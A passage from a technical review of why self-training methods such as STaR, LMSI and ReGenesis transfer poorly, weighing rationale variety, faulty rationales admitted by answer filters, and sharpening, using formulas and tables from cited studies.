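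The adaptation stage is harder to reconcile with the claim that STaR's rationales are too task-specific. This stage makes a guideline more specific to the task, yet transfer fell from 7.6 to 2.2 points when the model skipped it. A general guideline may be too vague for a small model to act on. If so, some specificity is useful, and "too task-specific" at best only partly describes what is wrong with STaR's rationales.

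BIG-Bench Hard accounts for about 40% of the gap between the full method and the version without outlines. On the other five tests, transfer is +7.4 points for the full method, +3.3 without adaptation, +2.8 without outlines and +1.6 for STaR. The full method is still clearly ahead, but the two versions with a part removed are close to STaR. Each row comes from a single trained model.

In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues kept all 25 guidelines and all three writing stages, but showed the model the correct answer to every question, not only the ones it had failed. Transfer was +4.5 points when the model saw the answer in the first two stages, and +3.3 when it also saw the answer while writing the rationale. The guidelines were unchanged, so their variety can't explain why transfer was three or four points lower than with the full method. Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to lower-quality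 rationales.

### Measuring variety directly

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) had already found that models trained on their own outputs improved on benchmarks while their answers became less varied and their performance on unfamiliar problems declined. But the study measured variety in the trained models' answers, and the training step itself could have reduced that variety. Testing whether narrow rationales explain the poor transfer requires measuring variety in the training data.

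Sampling many solutions to a problem doesn't guarantee that they use different strategies. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,600 mathematics problems with at least ten model-written solutions each. A language model judged that for 58% of the problems, all the solutions followed essentially the same strategy.

To find the exceptions, Ju and colleagues summarize each solution as a short list of steps. For every step in the shorter list, they find the step in the longer list that is closest in meaning, and then average the distances:

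D(A, B) = (1/m) Σ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here m is the number of steps in the shorter solution A, and d is the distance in meaning between a step of A and a step of B. If B only retells A in more detail, every step has a close match and D stays low. They used this measure to pick the most different pair of solutions for each of 100 problems. A separate judge found that the strategies differed in 53% of these pairs, compared with 27% of random pairs and 44% of pairs chosen by the language model Qwen3-14B. Many problems had no pair with different strategies, so none of these methods could have come near 100%. Still, Qwen3-14B missed differences that the comparison of steps found, which is a reason for caution about the groups that the smaller Mistral-7B produced.

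Ju and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 solutions each. The first copy trained on three different solutions to each of 100 problems, and the second on one solution to each of 300 problems. With one attempt per problem, they scored about the same. With 16 attempts, the share of problems solved at least once was 2.8 percentage points higher for the copy trained on three solutions per problem. Variety had widened the range of problems the model could solve without improving its typical answer. All the tests were in mathematics, and a different model wrote the training solutions.

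*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest correlation between variety and transfer. Its measure of variety, G-Vendi, compares the effects of training examples instead of their wording. It uses a small model to calculate the direction in which training on each example would move that model's parameters, then estimates how many distinct directions the dataset contains. The score is 1 if every example pushes the parameters the same way, and 50 if the examples push equally in 50 unrelated directions.

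Jung and colleagues trained more than 300 models on datasets of controlled size and quality. Among models trained on 100,000 mathematics examples, the rank correlation between G-Vendi and performance on unseen benchmarks was 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The correlation was 0.75 for a measure based on the meaning of the text. Models trained on varied sets of 10,000 examples often did better on the unseen benchmarks than models trained on less varied sets of 100,000, though size mattered more on familiar benchmarks.

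They also built two datasets to separate the effects of varied reasoning from those of varied topics. One contained many reasoning patterns, while the other took its problems from many imagined personas, which made its subjects and phrasing more varied. With 50,000 examples each, models trained on the first reached 63% of a strong reference model's accuracy on unseen benchmarks, and models trained on the second reached 42%, even though the persona dataset had scored higher on the text-based measure of variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports a related "diversity illusion" in self-play, where a model helps to generate its own training problems, and identifies it as a key cause of collapse.

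These findings support the idea that varied reasoning helps, but they don't show that a lack of variety explains STaR's results. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the training data for much smaller models, and the problems varied as well as the solutions, whereas in STaR the questions are fixed and only the rationales can vary. The unseen benchmarks were also the same broad kind of task as the training data, since both were mathematics.

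A closer test used solutions from the model in training. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's sampled solutions into a more varied and a less varied set during reinforcement learning, and trained a separate model on each. They measured variety by how little a solution's wording overlapped with other solutions to the same question, and by what share of its formulas appeared in none of the others. The model trained on the more varied set scored 1.8 points higher in-domain and 2.6 points higher out-of-domain. The explanation predicts this pattern, but the gap is modest. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show whether training on the less varied set would have hurt the starting model. Reinforcement learning also differs from STaR in ways that could affect transfer.

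In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested whether varied solutions help in ordinary fine-tuning. They used fixed rules to describe the sequence of reasoning steps in each solution. From one pool, they chose a set of solutions with varied sequences and a set of equal size with similar ones. They fine-tuned a model on each set, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning. In one version of the experiment, where a single model had written the whole pool, the model trained on the varied set scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher across ten mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem.

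That advantage appeared after reinforcement learning, a stage that STaR doesn't have. In a separate check before that stage, the model trained on varied routes had slightly lower average accuracy. But it had both successes and failures on 54.7% of 64 mathematics problems drawn from the reinforcement learning's training set, against 46.9% for the other model, and this kind of reinforcement learning can only learn from such mixed results. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of a mixed result in G attempts is

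1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts, raising p from 1% to 10% raises the chance of a mixed result from about 8% to 57%. A small improvement on very hard problems can therefore make a large difference later, even if average accuracy falls. Zhang and colleagues did not test it, but repeated rounds of STaR might benefit similarly, since without rationalization a question enters the training data only after a successful attempt.

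It may also matter whether the variety is between problems or within each one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compares training sets in which different problems have different styles of solution (computer code or ordinary language) with sets in which each problem has several. Models trained on the first kind of set still drifted towards a few styles, while those trained on the second largely kept their range. ReGenesis can keep up to five rationales per question, each from a different guideline, so its variety is mostly of the second kind. The 2026 comparison used GSM8K test questions, however, so it doesn't measure transfer to new kinds of task.

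### Variety and sound reasoning

Some models that write varied solutions still transfer badly to new kinds of task. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several models on only eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B wrote more varied solutions than the Qwen models but improved less on science questions. By the time its training scores levelled off, it had gained 3.9 points on one science benchmark, compared with 7.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10.5 for a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with extra mathematical pretraining.

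Rahman and colleagues then had a language model judge whether each solution's reasoning supported its answer. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't justify them. When they counted variety only among solutions with supporting reasoning, Llama's advantage in mathematics disappeared. In all three training subjects, the model that generalized best had the widest range of well-supported solutions. The models also differed in pretraining, which could have produced both the sounder reasoning and the better transfer. Even so, the result counts against treating variety as useful in itself. The headmaster rationale with its 13-month calendar would raise most measures of variety, but a model would probably learn nothing useful from it.

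*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that training on solutions with wrong final answers improves out-of-domain results, and attributes this to variety. It classifies the errors into nine main types and 22 subtypes, while correct solutions tend to follow more uniform templates. If that is right, the answer filter in STaR, LMSI and ReGenesis removes much of the variety that would help. But many of the wrong solutions also contain stretches of valid reasoning, so the benefit could come from those instead.

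## Second explanation: the answer filter keeps faulty reasoning

The answer filter keeps any rationale that reaches the accepted answer, even through a false step. A rationale with such a step is called a *false-positive rationale*. According to the second explanation, training on these rationales teaches the model shortcuts that fail on other kinds of question. The shortcuts seem to work on the training dataset because the filter keeps only the cases where the answer was right.

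### How much faulty reasoning gets through

The amount depends on how easily bad reasoning can reach the right answer. Let q be the chance that the model reasons soundly about a question, and suppose that sound reasoning always gives the correct answer. Let g be the chance that faulty reasoning gives it anyway. Of all attempts, the filter keeps a fraction q that are sound and a fraction (1 − q)g that are faulty. The faulty share of the training data is then

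(1 − q)g / (q + (1 − q)g)

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of unreliable reward signals, calls g a checker's false-positive rate, but it counts a correct answer with flawed steps as a false positive only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning.

With q = 0.3, a thousand attempts give the following results:

| Kind of answer | g | Sound rationales kept | Faulty rationales kept | Faulty share |
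|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0.02 | 300 | 14 | 4% |
| Five options | 0.2 | 300 | 140 | 32% |
| Yes or no | 0.5 | 300 | 350 | 54% |

These inputs are illustrative. For five-option and yes-or-no questions, g is the chance that a blind guess is correct. The value 0.02 represents the occasional error that doesn't change a numerical answer.

The faulty share grows on harder questions. If q falls to 0.1, it rises to 15% for numerical answers, 64% for five options and 82% for yes or no. Sampling many attempts makes the problem worse. On a question the model cannot solve soundly, ten independent guesses include a correct one 18% of the time for numerical answers (g = 0.02), 89% for five options and 99.9% for yes or no. A method that samples heavily will therefore find a rationale with the correct answer for nearly every yes-or-no question, including those the model doesn't understand.

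### Faulty rationales in STaR

Zelikman and colleagues saw this on CommonsenseQA. Guessing gets 20% of its five-option questions right, and simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question get about 30%. They collected rationales that reached the correct answer badly:

- One question asks what someone might get from learning about science. The model writes that learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer is "increased knowledge". It restates the answer as the reason for it.
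- A squirrel has run up to its home, and the question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model observes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes "tree".
- Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The model writes that people wait for flights at an airport, then answers "train station", which the dataset marks as correct. This came from a run whose training examples included some with the answer marked, and the model had learned to follow the mark.

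STaR still seems to have improved the reasoning overall. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, and asked crowdworkers to rank the rationales by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale higher.

Zelikman and colleagues' experiments with *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, support the explanation more strongly. They tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of rationalization, hoping to collect more correct answers. The resulting models were consistently worse than those trained on ordinary low-temperature attempts alone. The researchers say that higher temperatures produce more correct answers from incorrect reasoning, and that training on bad or irrelevant reasoning "prevents generalization".

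The damage was clearest in addition, where the scratchpads became meaningless and the model stopped improving. A wrong scratchpad almost always gives a wrong sum, but GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. When sound reasoning is that rare, even a few lucky answers can make up a large share of the kept rationales. If q and g are both 0.01, about half of them are faulty. However, "generalization" here means solving new problems of the same kind, and Zelikman and colleagues did not test these models on a different kind of task.

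### Right answers from wrong steps in newer models

Recent measurements vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a fault. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step, ignoring slips that did not affect the result. False positives became more common as problems got harder, as the formula predicts. Models specialized for mathematics had lower rates than general models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general model with 70 billion. The researchers argue that self-training on such solutions teaches a model mainly the answers, but they did not train a model to test this.

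Strong models still produce some correct answers with faulty reasoning on hard mathematics. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of language models to look for defects in solutions to AIME 2026, a competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The model tested, nemotron-3-super, got 80% of the problems right. The panel found an average of 0.17 fatal defects in its correct solutions and 2.31 in its wrong ones. So at most 17% of the correct solutions had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several. Blind guessing among a thousand numbers would almost never give the right answer, so either the panel flagged some valid reasoning or the model had other ways to reach the answer.

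One such way is to recall the answer from memory. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe "miracle steps", where a solution suddenly states the correct result after failed attempts. They had a 4-billion-parameter model answer competition problems without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers to each. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. The figure was 83% for problems with a miracle step, against 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty solution. The researchers suspect that the model had seen many of the answers in pretraining. If so, g can be much higher than 0.02 even for numerical answers, and a model could learn to write some plausible mathematics and then recall the result.

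Many of the faults are less serious. Of the 131 that Mang and colleagues classified, the largest group (34) were steps taken without checking a condition, such as dividing by x without showing that x isn't zero. Another 15 were errors that didn't affect the answer, like finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions with a correct answer and at least one error. In 22 of them, the model had repaired the error or left it on an abandoned path, or the error was in a side remark or calculation and didn't undermine the conclusion. The other two lacked a valid argument for the answer. Training on the 22 might teach some carelessness, but it probably wouldn't teach a shortcut.

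Faulty reasoning looks more common on logic problems. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports invalid deductions in eight of ten hand-checked outputs from a model rewarded only for the final answer, and in five of ten from a model rewarded for formally checked steps. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the type of task matters at least as much as the age of the model.

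### Certifying each deduction

If faulty rationales are the problem, removing them should help. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, tested this on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false puzzles with rules that are often invented, such as "Every wumpus is feisty". Their tool, LogicGuide, works as follows:

1. The model translates the puzzle's assumptions and its goal into formal notation.
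2. Whenever the model is about to draw a conclusion, a theorem prover lists the conclusions that follow in one step.
3. The model has to pick one of these, and then restates it in ordinary language.

This guarantees that each formal deduction is valid, but not that the model translated the puzzle correctly. Bad translations usually left the model unable to finish, and only 1.6% of guided solutions formally derived a wrong answer.

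The researchers ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B, using 200 puzzles that needed between one and five deductions, and compared three training sets:

| Rationales kept | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Unguided, correct answer | No meaningful improvement |
| Guided, correct answer | 72% to 80% after one round |
| Guided, correct answer, certified throughout | Up to 86% |

The second set still contained lucky guesses, because the model could make a few valid deductions, then give up and guess. The model had the guide for both the second and third sets, so the difference between them, about six points, is the best estimate of what filtering contributes. The wider gap between the first and third sets also includes the benefit of writing with the guide.

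To test transfer, Poesia and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to PrOntoQA and a similar dataset, ProofWriter, and gave it ReClor's exam questions without the guide. The starting model scored 52.5%. Training on unguided solutions raised this to 58.3%, and training on guided ones to 65.0%. The three models ranked similarly on six legal reasoning tasks.

Guided solutions more than doubled the gain on ReClor, which supports the view that faulty reasoning holds transfer back. But the unguided solutions also helped, by 5.8 points, even though many of the correct ones were probably lucky, since the unguided model performed at about chance level on ProofWriter. This is some evidence against the view that faulty reasoning makes a model worse than it started. Part of both gains may have come from style, because both trained models picked up a terse way of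 reasoning from the puzzles, while the starting model's reasoning was wordy and unfocused.

### Asking follow-up questions

A theorem prover is little use for checking reasoning about everyday situations. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) introduced CREST, a method for multiple-choice questions that tests each rationale on follow-up questions. The model writes 16 rationales per question, then uses each one to judge whether each answer option is correct. A rationale that clearly supports its conclusion should lead to the right reply each time. The filter removes rationales that reached the wrong answer or led to too many wrong replies on the follow-ups.

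Lee and colleagues compared this with filtering by the answer alone:

| Model and filter | ReClor (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, answer only | 64.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, with follow-ups | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 7B, answer only | 66.9 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 7B, with follow-ups | 67.9 | 84.2 | 80.5 |

The stricter filter gives higher scores in all six comparisons, but by only 0.5 to 1.7 points. A second training stage, in which the model learns to prefer rationales that did better on the follow-ups, brought Llama to 69.5% on ReClor. All these scores are in-domain, so they don't show whether the filter improves transfer.

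The follow-ups also measure consistency more than soundness. With five options, a rationale that firmly supports one wrong option should fail the follow-ups about that option and the correct one, and pass the other three. About 60% of the wrong-answer rationales on CommonsenseQA passed exactly three. Similarly, a rationale that firmly supports the right option with faulty reasoning could pass all five.

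Mang and colleagues judged the reasoning itself. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write marking criteria for each problem, trained a smaller model to score solutions against them, and used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the resulting model produced at least one solution that Gemini judged sound for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for a model rewarded for answers alone. Miracle steps fell by 71%. The effect was much larger than CREST's, but some of it may come from Gemini's knowledge of how to solve the problems, and all four test sets were mathematics.

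### Showing the model the answer

Giving the model the correct answer pushes g towards 1, since almost any reasoning can end in an answer the model already has. At g = 1 the filter removes nothing. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) found little sign that the hint makes up for this by improving the reasoning. Showing four models the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons on PRMBench, which scores reasoning step by step.

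In the experiment where ReGenesis showed the model every answer, transfer was 1.2 points lower when the model could still see the answer while writing its reasoning than when it saw the answer only while planning. Peng and colleagues conclude that a hint at the writing stage lowers the quality of the reasoning.

The individual scores weaken this conclusion. Most of the gap comes from AQUA, where the planning-stage hint scored 50.0% and keeping the answer always in view scored 44.1%. On the other five tests the planning-stage hint leads by an average of only 0.2 points, and on BIG-Bench Hard it is 1.7 points behind. The model trained on rationales written with the answer in view also did better than the starting model on average. If false-positive rationales were enough to cause a decline, one would expect to see it with this training set.

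### Whether guessable answers lead to worse transfer

The formula makes a prediction that the ReGenesis study's results can test. If faulty rationales reach the right answer by guessing, then a model's accuracy a equals q + (1 − q)g, and the faulty share becomes

g(1 − a) / (a(1 − g))

The table applies this to Mistral-7B's accuracy with three worked examples, taking g as 0.02 for numerical answers, 0.25 for questions with four options and 0.5 for yes-or-no questions. It leaves out NumGLUE, which mixes several kinds of answer. The last two columns repeat the average transfer from the same study.

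| Training set | Kind of answer | Accuracy (%) | Estimated faulty share | LMSI with known answers | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Number | 68.3 | 1% | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | Four options | 79.1 | 9% | −3.4 | +2.9 |
| ReClor | Four options | 59.4 | 23% | −1.2 | +1.4 |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 80.8 | 24% | −7.7 | +1.4 |

The transfer results don't support this explanation. STaR transferred worst from GSM8K, which should have the cleanest rationales. LMSI transferred worst from StrategyQA, as predicted, but best from ReClor, where the estimated share of rationales contaminated by guessing is almost the same. Guessing should also have contaminated both methods' StrategyQA rationales about equally, but their results differ by nine points. Four datasets are too few to settle the question, and the estimate covers only guessing, not rationalization or other ways of reaching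 the answer.

### Why a leaky filter may still help

A filter that lets through some faulty reasoning can still make the training data better than the model's unfiltered output. In the yes-or-no example, filtering reduced the share of faulty attempts from 70% to 54%. In general, the filter multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by 1/g. If the model reproduced the mix of sound and faulty reasoning in its training data after each round, three rounds at g = 0.5 would raise q, the share of sound reasoning, from 0.30 to 0.46, 0.63 and then 0.77.

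*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar result for reinforcement learning. In its model, the outcome depends on the rate at which a checker accepts correct solutions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the difference is positive, training eliminates the wrong kinds of solution, and checker errors mostly just slow this down. If it is negative, the wrong kinds come to dominate. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial checker errors, the turning point was at zero, as predicted.

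STaR didn't behave this way on PrOntoQA, where two rounds brought no meaningful improvement. One possible reason is that real errors are not independent of one another. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two programming benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so a shortcut that produces that program passes as reliably as sound reasoning, and the filter doesn't select against it. A memorized answer could even pass more often than a real attempt at the problem, which may contain an arithmetic slip.

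### The cost of other filters

LMSI's majority vote can also let in a wrong answer when the model gives it repeatedly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, sampling eight answers per problem. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on, which makes it easier for a wrong answer to win the vote.

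In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, this made training less effective. Across their five training datasets, LMSI raised in-domain accuracy by an average of 1.0 point with voting and 6.3 points with known answers. ReGenesis reached 76.6% on GSM8K with known answers but only 62.8% with voting. So what the filter keeps clearly affects accuracy on familiar tasks, at least when it keeps wrong answers.

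Stricter filters have the opposite problem of discarding too much. When Lee and colleagues required a rationale to pass every follow-up question, they kept 42% of the rationales on CommonsenseQA and 74% on ARC-Challenge. This gave higher accuracy than no follow-up filter, but allowing two failures gave the highest. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such a trade-off. It considers a checker that must learn which of many candidate rules for judging reasoning is correct. If the checker may both accept faulty rationales and reject sound ones, its mistakes grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it might make about ten mistakes with a thousand candidates. If it may never accept a faulty rationale, in the worst case it makes nearly a thousand mistakes, all of them rejections of sound reasoning.

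A strict filter also shifts the training data towards easy questions. Suppose the model reasons soundly 90% of the time on one yes-or-no question and 10% of the time on another, and its faulty reasoning reaches the right answer half the time. The answer filter keeps 95% of the attempts on the first question and 55% on the second, while a perfect filter would keep 90% and 10%. With the perfect filter, the easy question would supply nine times as many rationales as the hard one, instead of fewer than twice as many. Keeping at most five rationales per question, as Peng and colleagues do, reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, since 32 attempts at the hard question would yield only about three sound rationales.

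## Third explanation: fine-tuning narrows the model

Training on filtered rationales could make a model worse at other tasks even if every rationale were sound and the training set contained several ways of reasoning. Repeated filtering favours whichever way works best on the training questions, and the model may then use it on every task. Researchers usually call this sharpening or diversity collapse. Changing the parameters may also overwrite abilities that the training questions don't require, which is usually called forgetting.

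### How the filter favours one strategy

In the reinforcement-learning view of STaR that Zelikman and colleagues give, the answer filter acts as a reward of 1 or 0, and training roughly maximizes the average reward. This reward never penalizes a correct rationale. But the probabilities of all possible rationales add up to one, so making some more likely makes others less likely. Suppose the model has a few strategies for a kind of question. It uses one of them with frequency p, that strategy succeeds at rate c, and the average success rate over all the strategies is c̄. If a single adjustable score sets how often the model uses each strategy, each step towards a higher average reward changes that score in proportion to

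p(c − c̄)

A strategy with a below-average success rate loses ground, even though its correct rationales pass the filter and may be perfectly sound.

Suppose also that fine-tuning works perfectly, so that the model ends up using each strategy as often as it appears in the training data. A strategy's share of that data is proportional to p × c, its frequency times its chance of passing the filter. The next round multiplies by c again, and after n rounds the strategy's weight is proportional to

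p × cⁿ

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also describes a single round as a reweighting of the model's own outputs. Returning to the original parameters each round, as STaR does, doesn't prevent this, because the latest model still generates the training data.

Suppose the model writes an equation (strategy A) 60% of the time and checks each possible answer against the facts (strategy B) the other 40%. In the training domain, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 60%. In another domain, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 90%.

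| Rounds | A's share (%) | Accuracy in the training domain (%) | Accuracy in the other domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 78 | 60 |
| 1 | 69 | 81 | 55 |
| 3 | 84 | 85 | 48 |
| 5 | 92 | 88 | 44 |
| 10 | 99 | 90 | 41 |

The model gains 10 points in the training domain over five rounds and loses 16 in the other domain. It has changed only how often it uses each strategy, not how well it carries out each one.

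In this example, the gain from each round equals the variance of the strategies' success rates divided by their average. The first round adds 2.8 points and the sixth only 0.8, because the earlier rounds have trained the model to use A almost always, which leaves little variance. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that when a model retrains only on selected outputs, its average reward rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the reward.

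### What the example assumes

Accuracy falls from 60% to 44% only if the model uses strategy A more often in both domains, which the formula doesn't require. A model could learn to write equations for word problems and still check answers against facts in the other domain, where its accuracy would stay at 60%. If a tenth of the shift carried over, accuracy there would fall to about 58%. If A were also the better strategy in the other domain, the shift would raise accuracy there.

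The explanation therefore predicts losses mainly on tasks that reward different strategies than the training task does. That doesn't fit the worst losses on record very well. After one round of training on mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Yuan and colleagues tested lost an average of 20 points on four tests, three of which were also mathematics. In the example, the model would lose 20 points only if it stopped using B completely, which doesn't happen after any number of rounds.

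The formula also assumes that each strategy keeps the same success rate from round to round. If a model could learn exactly which texts were correct, the filter would have nothing to remove after the first round. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in this idealized case, the model ends up producing only top-reward outputs, in the same proportions to one another as before. With a 0-or-1 reward, every correct rationale is a top-reward output, so A's share would stay at 69% after the first round.

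Chance can narrow a model even when its strategies are equally good. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case of reinforcement learning with several equally good options and one bad one. Standard methods settle on a single good option, because an option that is reinforced by chance becomes more likely to be chosen and reinforced again. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this, but it can't make the final mix of options more varied than the original one.

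STaR could narrow the model faster than the example suggests, because it takes the model's most probable output for each question instead of sampling at random. If A were the most probable strategy for every question, B would enter the training data only through rationalization. Real models favour different strategies for different questions, so the effect is probably less extreme.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

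LMSI improves a model without any correct answers to learn from. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), a different team from LMSI's, try to explain how a model can improve by training on its own text, which adds no outside information. They suggest that models are often better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. If so, training can improve a model by moving probability towards the responses it already rates highly, which is called *sharpening*.

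The simplest way to rate a response is by the probability the model assigns to it. A fully sharpened model would then produce its most probable response almost every time. In one version of the theory, a moderate amount of sharpening squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to one. A model that used two strategies 60% and 40% of the time would then use them 69% and 31% of the time, whether or not the first was more accurate.

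This describes LMSI better than STaR, because LMSI uses majority voting, which is one of the ratings that Huang, Block and colleagues test, while STaR checks answers against an outside source. But both methods can only promote responses that the model already produces. They measure this limit by averaging 1/p over the questions, where p is the probability of the response the model rates highest. For a single question, 1/p is 2 if p is one half and 1,000 if p is one in a thousand. The number of samples needed grows with this average.

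To test the idea, they sampled 50 responses per question, fine-tuned a model on the most probable one, and compared its accuracy with that of the starting model's most probable output. Phi-3.5-Mini improved by 19% on MATH, 12% on PrOntoQA and 2% on GSM8K, relative to its starting accuracy. Mistral-7B improved by 9% on MATH, though with a wide margin of error. All these results are in-domain and come from the best point in training.

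Sharpening can also reinforce a tendency that hurts performance. When the researchers picked the most probable of several responses, without any training, one GPT-3.5 model did worse on GSM8K as the number of responses grew. Short responses tend to have higher probability, and these left out useful reasoning.

LMSI seems to have sharpened PaLM-540B. Huang and colleagues found that self-consistency worked best at a temperature of 0.7 before training and 1.2 afterwards, and they attribute the change to less varied outputs. At temperature T, sampling replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales. If a model gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, it samples them 96% and 4% of the time at 0.7, and 86% and 14% at 1.2. A model with overly concentrated probabilities needs the higher temperature to produce the different attempts that voting relies on.

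But PaLM-540B also gained accuracy on all six unseen benchmarks after this training, so narrower outputs don't always mean worse transfer. The narrowing was also incomplete. Voting still raised the trained model's GSM8K score from 73.5% to 82.1%, which would be impossible if all its attempts at each question gave the same answer.

### Progress or Regress?

*Progress or Regress?* tracks accuracy, variety and transfer over several rounds of training. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B separately on four datasets: CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (short Python programming problems). The first round used the datasets' own solutions. In each later round, the latest model wrote 50 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained it on the correct ones. The table gives accuracy after the first round and in the best later round.

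| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 → 72.2 | 73.4 → 77.8 | 75.4 → 78.1 |
| GSM8K | 41.6 → 53.9 | 61.8 → 68.9 | 66.4 → 69.1 |
| MATH | 5.9 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 15.4 | 15.3 → 18.7 |
| MBPP | 19.0 → 21.4 | 35.2 → 35.8 | 44.2 → 44.8 |

All twelve scores rose, by an average of about 4 points, although choosing the best round afterwards slightly inflates the gains. Accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

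Wu and colleagues then tested whether Mistral-7B had learned to solve new problems. They took the test problems that a later version solved but the first-round version had missed, and gave the first-round version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once. The researchers conclude that the training mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce. This test can overstate what the first-round version was able to solve, because a model can get a five-option question right by guessing within 64 attempts, and can reach a correct numerical answer through faulty reasoning.

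In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many grams of chips a person can eat with 200 calories left for the day. A 300-gram bag holds five servings of 250 calories each, so the answer is 48 grams. In the first two rounds, the model's most probable answer was 1,050 grams, more than three times the contents of the bag. Its random attempts in those rounds gave answers from 40 to 1,200 grams, including some that were correct. In later rounds, its most probable answer was usually 48, and many of the attempts used nearly the same sentences.

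That example comes from a second training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Wu and colleagues also tried alternating DPO with ordinary fine-tuning. Under all three methods, Mistral-7B's solutions, both correct and incorrect, became less varied in their wording, meaning and equations.

For the transfer test, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy fell over the rounds under ordinary fine-tuning and under the alternating method, but rose under DPO. They also measured the gap between the easiest and hardest levels:

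(accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

For example, a model that solved 60% of the easiest problems and 15% of the hardest would score 0.75. The gap widened under all three methods. Even where overall accuracy rose, it improved on easier problems and fell on harder ones.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may have caused the decline in transfer, but their own results give reasons to doubt this. Variety also fell under DPO, yet overall transfer improved. When they ran the alternating method on Llama-2-70B, the model's solutions became less varied while its accuracy on MATH rose.

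The first round also complicates the comparison, because it trained the models on the datasets' own solutions before they learned from any they had generated. The declines are therefore measured from a fine-tuned model and don't measure transfer from the starting model. GSM8K and MATH algebra are both mathematics, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to other kinds of task.

### How much variety disappears

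A model's accuracy can rise while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves each of two problems half the time, it has a 94% chance of solving any given one within four attempts. If training changes its success rates to 90% and 20%, its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 50% to 55%. But its average chance of success within four attempts falls from 94% to 80%, because it now often fails the second problem all four times.

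Dang and colleagues found this pattern when fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on mathematics written by another model. Accuracy on one attempt kept rising, while the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts peaked early and then fell. The model increasingly put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem. The effect was weaker in a test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a broad mixture of mathematics, science and programming, where success over many attempts still rose, but more slowly.

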